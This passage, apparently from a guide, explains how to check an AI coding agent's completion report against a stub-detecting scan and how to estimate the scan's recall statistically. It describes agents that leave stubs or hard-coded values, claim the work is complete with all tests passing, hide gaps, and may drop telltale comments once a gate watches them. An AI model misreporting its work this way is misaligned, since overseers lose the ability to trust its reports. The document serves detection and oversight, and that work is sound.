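```text
The refund feature is complete. send_refund raises an error until you
add the payment provider's key. recent_orders returns sample data for
now. All tests pass.
```

Before comparing anything, make sure that the report and the scan refer to the same commit, that the diff isn't empty and that the scan actually ran. A short program, `compare.py`, can then check whether the report mentions each function that the tree pass flagged:

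```python
import re, sys

with open(sys.argv[1], encoding="utf-8") as file:
    report = file.read()
names = {match[1] for line in sys.stdin
         if (match := re.match(r".*:\d+: \w+: (\w+): ", line))}
for name in sorted(names):
    found = re.search(rf"\b{name}\b", report)
    print(f"{name}: {'mentioned' if found else 'not mentioned'}")
```

The command `python scan.py refunds.py | python compare.py report.txt` prints:

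```text
is_already_refunded: not mentioned
notify_customer: not mentioned
send_refund: mentioned
```

The program leaves out findings from the text pass because they have a line number but no function name, so someone has to look those up by hand.

A mention isn't necessarily an admission, since "`send_refund` works" also mentions the function, so someone has to read the report and list the gaps it discloses. Transluce's rule is useful here: a caveat counts only if it names the specific gap. For example, "Let me know if you hit issues" doesn't disclose that the shop never emails its customers.

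A language model can do this reading for many pull requests if it gets detailed guidance of the kind Yang and colleagues tested.

Each function then falls into one of four groups:

| Scan | Completion report | Functions | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Admission | `send_refund` | Decide whether to accept the gap |
| Finding | No admission | `notify_customer`, `is_already_refunded` | Send the work back and check the rest of the report closely |
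| No finding | Admission | `recent_orders` | Have the agent finish it or make it raise an error |
| No finding | No admission | `to_euros` and the three finished functions | Test the behaviour |

The scan alone finds three of the five substitutions, and the report alone discloses two. Together they cover four, because the scan could not detect that `recent_orders` returns sample data, but the agent admitted it in the report. This admission should also go into the code, since the next person or agent to edit the file may never see the report.

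In the second group, the finding contradicts the agent's claim that the feature is complete. Some findings will be false alarms, so it's worth reading the code before concluding that the claim is wrong. If it is wrong, the agent's other claims need checking too. You can check "All tests pass" by looking in the session log for a test run after the last edit, or by running the tests again. You can check a claim about a feature by finding the changed code that provides it and making sure the program calls that code.

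The last group is the largest and includes `to_euros`, the one substitution that neither the scan nor the report reveals. The first functions to test are those that depend on something outside the program, such as a database, a payment provider or a current exchange rate, because an agent without access to it can't write a working version. For `to_euros`, it is enough to change the exchange rate supplied to the program and see whether the result changes.

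## Measuring what the scan misses in your own code

The refund example has five known substitutions, and the scan finds three. In real code, a team can only find out what the scan missed by reading some of the functions it did not flag. Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over every relevant document from a collection too large to read, and their methods for estimating what a search missed also work for code.

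Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%, although 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. A code scan with few false alarms can likewise lead a team to overestimate how much it finds.

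### Setting up the audit

Suppose a team collects 400 functions that agents added in recent pull requests, excluding test files. Each function counts as one unit, except that near-identical functions from one script count once between them. The team should use each function as it was when the scan first ran, because the gate forces changes to flagged functions before the merge. The sample can't include requested functions that the agent never wrote, so the team has to look for those separately by comparing the request with the code.

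Next, the team writes down what counts as a substitution before labelling starts. One workable rule is that a function is a substitution if the task asked for a lookup, calculation or action that the function doesn't attempt. A stub counts even if the agent disclosed it, but ordinary bugs and work the user agreed to postpone don't. Labellers need the original request beside the code to recognise cases like `to_euros`. They should also check that the program calls the function.

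The scan flags 30 of the 400 functions. The team checks all 30, plus a random 200 of the 370 unflagged ones, in mixed order:

```python
import random

rng = random.Random(2026)
batch = flagged + rng.sample(unflagged, 200)
rng.shuffle(batch)
```

The labellers shouldn't see the scan's output. The *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia sets out the same procedure for an antitrust case about peanut farming. An expert reads a mixed sample of documents that the first review accepted and rejected, without knowing which are which. Blinding is imperfect with code because a labeller who sees a TODO can guess that the scan flagged it.

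Two people label the whole batch separately. In the manual check by Mahmud and colleagues, one person took 2 hours to check 100 functions and the other took 2.5. At that rate, 230 functions would take each person about five hours, and probably longer if the requests are complicated.

### Comparing the labels

Suppose the first person marks 28 substitutions and the second 26, with 23 in common. They agree on 222 of the 230 functions, or 96.5%, but most of that is agreement about obviously finished code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

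kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.965 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793) ≈ 0.83

The chance figure is how often two people would agree if they assigned the same number of each label at random. For comparison, two members of Gong and colleagues' team reached 0.89 when they labelled pull request descriptions. A low kappa usually means the written rule is unclear, and the team should fix the rule and label again before calculating anything else.

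The two people then discuss the eight functions they disagreed on and settle on 27 substitutions, 21 of them flagged and 6 unflagged. They should keep a record of the original labels, because a single decision can shift the result. One more substitution among the unflagged functions would lower the recall estimate by three to four percentage points.

### Estimating recall

Precision is 21/30, or 70%. For recall, the team has to scale up the 6 misses, because it read only 200 of the 370 unflagged functions:

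missed substitutions ≈ 370 × 6/200 = 11.1

recall ≈ 21 / (21 + 11.1) ≈ 65%

The court's order uses the same formula, except that it also samples the accepted documents. Checking every flagged function is better when there are only 30, but a sample will do when there are thousands. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) ran simulations with a large collection and got close to the narrowest possible range for recall by drawing about a fifth of the sample from retrieved documents and the rest from the others, although this leaves precision less certain.

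The 65% depends on which 200 functions happened to be in the sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval, as given in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found in the sample (0.03), n is the sample size (200) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The steps are:

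- centre: 0.03 + 3.84/400 = 0.0396
- spread: 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/200 + 3.84/160,000) = 0.0255
- divisor: 1 + 3.84/200 = 1.0192
- lower limit: (0.0396 − 0.0255) / 1.0192 ≈ 1.4%
- upper limit: (0.0396 + 0.0255) / 1.0192 ≈ 6.4%

Applied to 370 functions, these limits mean between 5.1 and 23.6 missed substitutions. Recall is therefore between 21/44.6, or 47%, and 21/26.1, or 80%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is unreliable for rare events. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports how often the formula's supposed 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. With a sample of 591 it does so 94.5% of the time, but with 592 only 79.2%. If a sample contains no substitutions, the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though the team has read only part of the code.

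The Wilson range has a smaller flaw here. The team has already found 6 missed substitutions, so recall for this batch can't be above 21/27, or 78%, and the upper end of 80% is impossible. The formula treats the 370 functions as an endless supply and ignores the fact that the team has read more than half of them. Webber recommends a method that takes this into account, and the Python library SciPy can do the calculation:

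```python
from scipy.stats import betabinom

print(betabinom.ppf([0.025, 0.975], 170, 6.5, 194.5))
```

The 170 is the number of unread functions. The other two numbers are the 6 substitutions and 194 finished functions in the sample, with 0.5 added to each. The result is 1 to 13 further substitutions. The scan therefore missed between 7 and 19 in total, and its recall is between 53% and 75%. Each person could instead read the remaining 170 functions in about four hours, which would remove the sampling error for this batch. The results for next month's code would still be uncertain, since the agent may do better or worse on other tasks.

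### When the sample contains no substitutions

If the 200 sampled functions had contained no substitutions, the formula would have put recall at 100%, which a sample of that size can't establish. By the rule of three, when an event doesn't occur in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 200 functions that is 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of finding no substitutions in 200 functions is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%.

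In a batch of 370, a rate of 1.5% means five or six missed substitutions and a recall of 79%. The rule of three is accurate enough for a batch of thousands, but it gives too high a figure for a batch this small. If the scan had missed four substitutions, all four would have to be among the 170 unread functions, and the chance of that is only about 4%. The team could therefore be fairly confident that the scan had missed at most three, which means a recall of 88% or higher.

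Small samples make a clean result easy to get. If 11 of the 370 functions are substitutions, a team that reads 20 functions will find none of them more than half the time. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to keep the sample small. A team should therefore choose its sample size in advance and report it with the recall.

### What the missed functions have in common

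The six missed substitutions are the most useful result of the audit because they show whether a better scan would help. Suppose two of them have a telltale comment in wording the scan doesn't search for, and the other four have no marker. Scaled up, the two represent 3.7 functions. An estimated (21 + 3.7)/32.1, or 77%, of substitutions are then announced, and the scan finds 21 of those 24.7, or 85%. More search phrases could raise recall from 65% to 77% at best. To find the rest, the team would need tests or a model that reads the original request.

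These are estimates from six functions, so the split is very rough. The wording of the two comments is still useful because the team can add it to the list immediately.

### Planting known stubs

A second test takes less than an hour. Someone creates a trial branch, adds stubs of each family and opens a pull request to see which ones the gate catches. With medium and high findings set to block, the scan built earlier should give these results:

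| Planted code | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` as the whole body | Warning |
| "FIXME: only returns the first page" above working code | Warning |
| `pass` as the whole body | Block |
| "In a real implementation" above `return False` | Block |
| "Hook up the bank later" above `return True` | No finding |
| "rest of the function unchanged" in place of code | Block |
| A fixed exchange rate with no comment | No finding |
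| `TODO(#482)` in a finished function | No finding |

Each blocking stub needs its own run, or someone has to read the log, because a single failure blocks the whole pull request even if the scan missed other stubs. The last row is a control for false alarms.

This test covers the whole gate as well as the patterns, so it can reveal that the job never started, that the check isn't required, or that the scan skips a folder. It's also worth planting a stub in a JavaScript file, since the workflow shown earlier passes only Python files to the scan. The team should close the pull request and delete the branch afterwards.

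Someone who didn't write the search patterns should write the stubs. Otherwise the planted comments will tend to contain phrases from the list, and the gate will catch them all. Real comments from the agent's past work are better than invented ones.

A team can't use planted stubs to measure how often each family occurs, because it decides how many to plant. Suppose a gate catches every marked stub and no unmarked ones. If the team plants five stubs from each of five marked families and five without a marker, the gate catches 25 of 30, or 83%. But the same gate catches only 50% of the agent's real substitutions if half of them have no marker. The sampling audit estimates the real mix. Planting is better for families too rare to turn up in a sample, such as omission comments.

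### How an audit can mislead

Labellers who know that a function passed the scan tend to read it less carefully. The trade article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (ACEDS) gives this as one reason lawyers overestimate recall when they sample only the documents their software rejected. It also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which such a sample gave an estimated recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the entire collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the estimate was 64%.

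In that study, the software had found the missing documents, but human reviewers had wrongly marked them as irrelevant. The same can happen in code when a developer dismisses a correct finding with a `scan-ok` comment. The scan then passes the function, so the audit should put suppressed findings in a separate group and check all of them. Wrongly suppressed findings count as missed if the audit is measuring how many substitutions get past the gate.

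Trivial functions cause a different problem. Of the 370 unflagged functions, perhaps 250 only store a value or pass one along, and an agent has little reason to fake those. A random sample will consist mostly of such functions. The 3% rate of substitutions then looks reassuringly low, although it could be around 9% among the 120 functions that do real work. The team can read all 120 and a random 80 of the others for the same effort, but then it has to scale up each group separately. If it finds 9 substitutions in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is

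9 + 250 × 1/80 ≈ 12 missed substitutions

and recall is about 63%. Treating the 200 as one random sample would give 18.5 missed substitutions and a recall of 53%.

The intervals also assume that the functions are independent. If five of the six missed substitutions come from one pull request in which the agent had no database access, the team has learned more about that session than about how the agent usually behaves. Mahmud and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole sections of their requirements documents rather than single functions. A team can resample whole pull requests, or at least report how many pull requests the substitutions came from.

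### When to repeat it

An audit describes one combination of model, instructions and scan, so the team should record all three with the result. The team should repeat the audit after changing the model version or the instruction file, since either change may lead the agent to use other phrases or leave fewer comments. A move to a new programming language or kind of task is also a reason to repeat it. The team should repeat it after turning the gate on too, because if the agent then starts deleting its telltale comments, the earlier audit will overstate how much the scan finds.

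A team can spread the work out by reading 20 unflagged functions a week, which gives a sample of 200 after ten weeks if the model and the instructions stay the same. If either changes, the team starts a new sample. The test with planted stubs can run automatically after every change to the scan or its workflow.

Small differences in recall between audits mean little. If recall rises from 65% to 72%, the scan may not have improved, because both figures are within the first audit's range of 53% to 75%. The importance of the missed items matters as well as the percentage. In its order, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but calls for more review and another round of validation if too many of the missed documents are important. For the shop, one missed function that allows double refunds would be reason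 enough to fix the scan and repeat the audit, whatever the recall.
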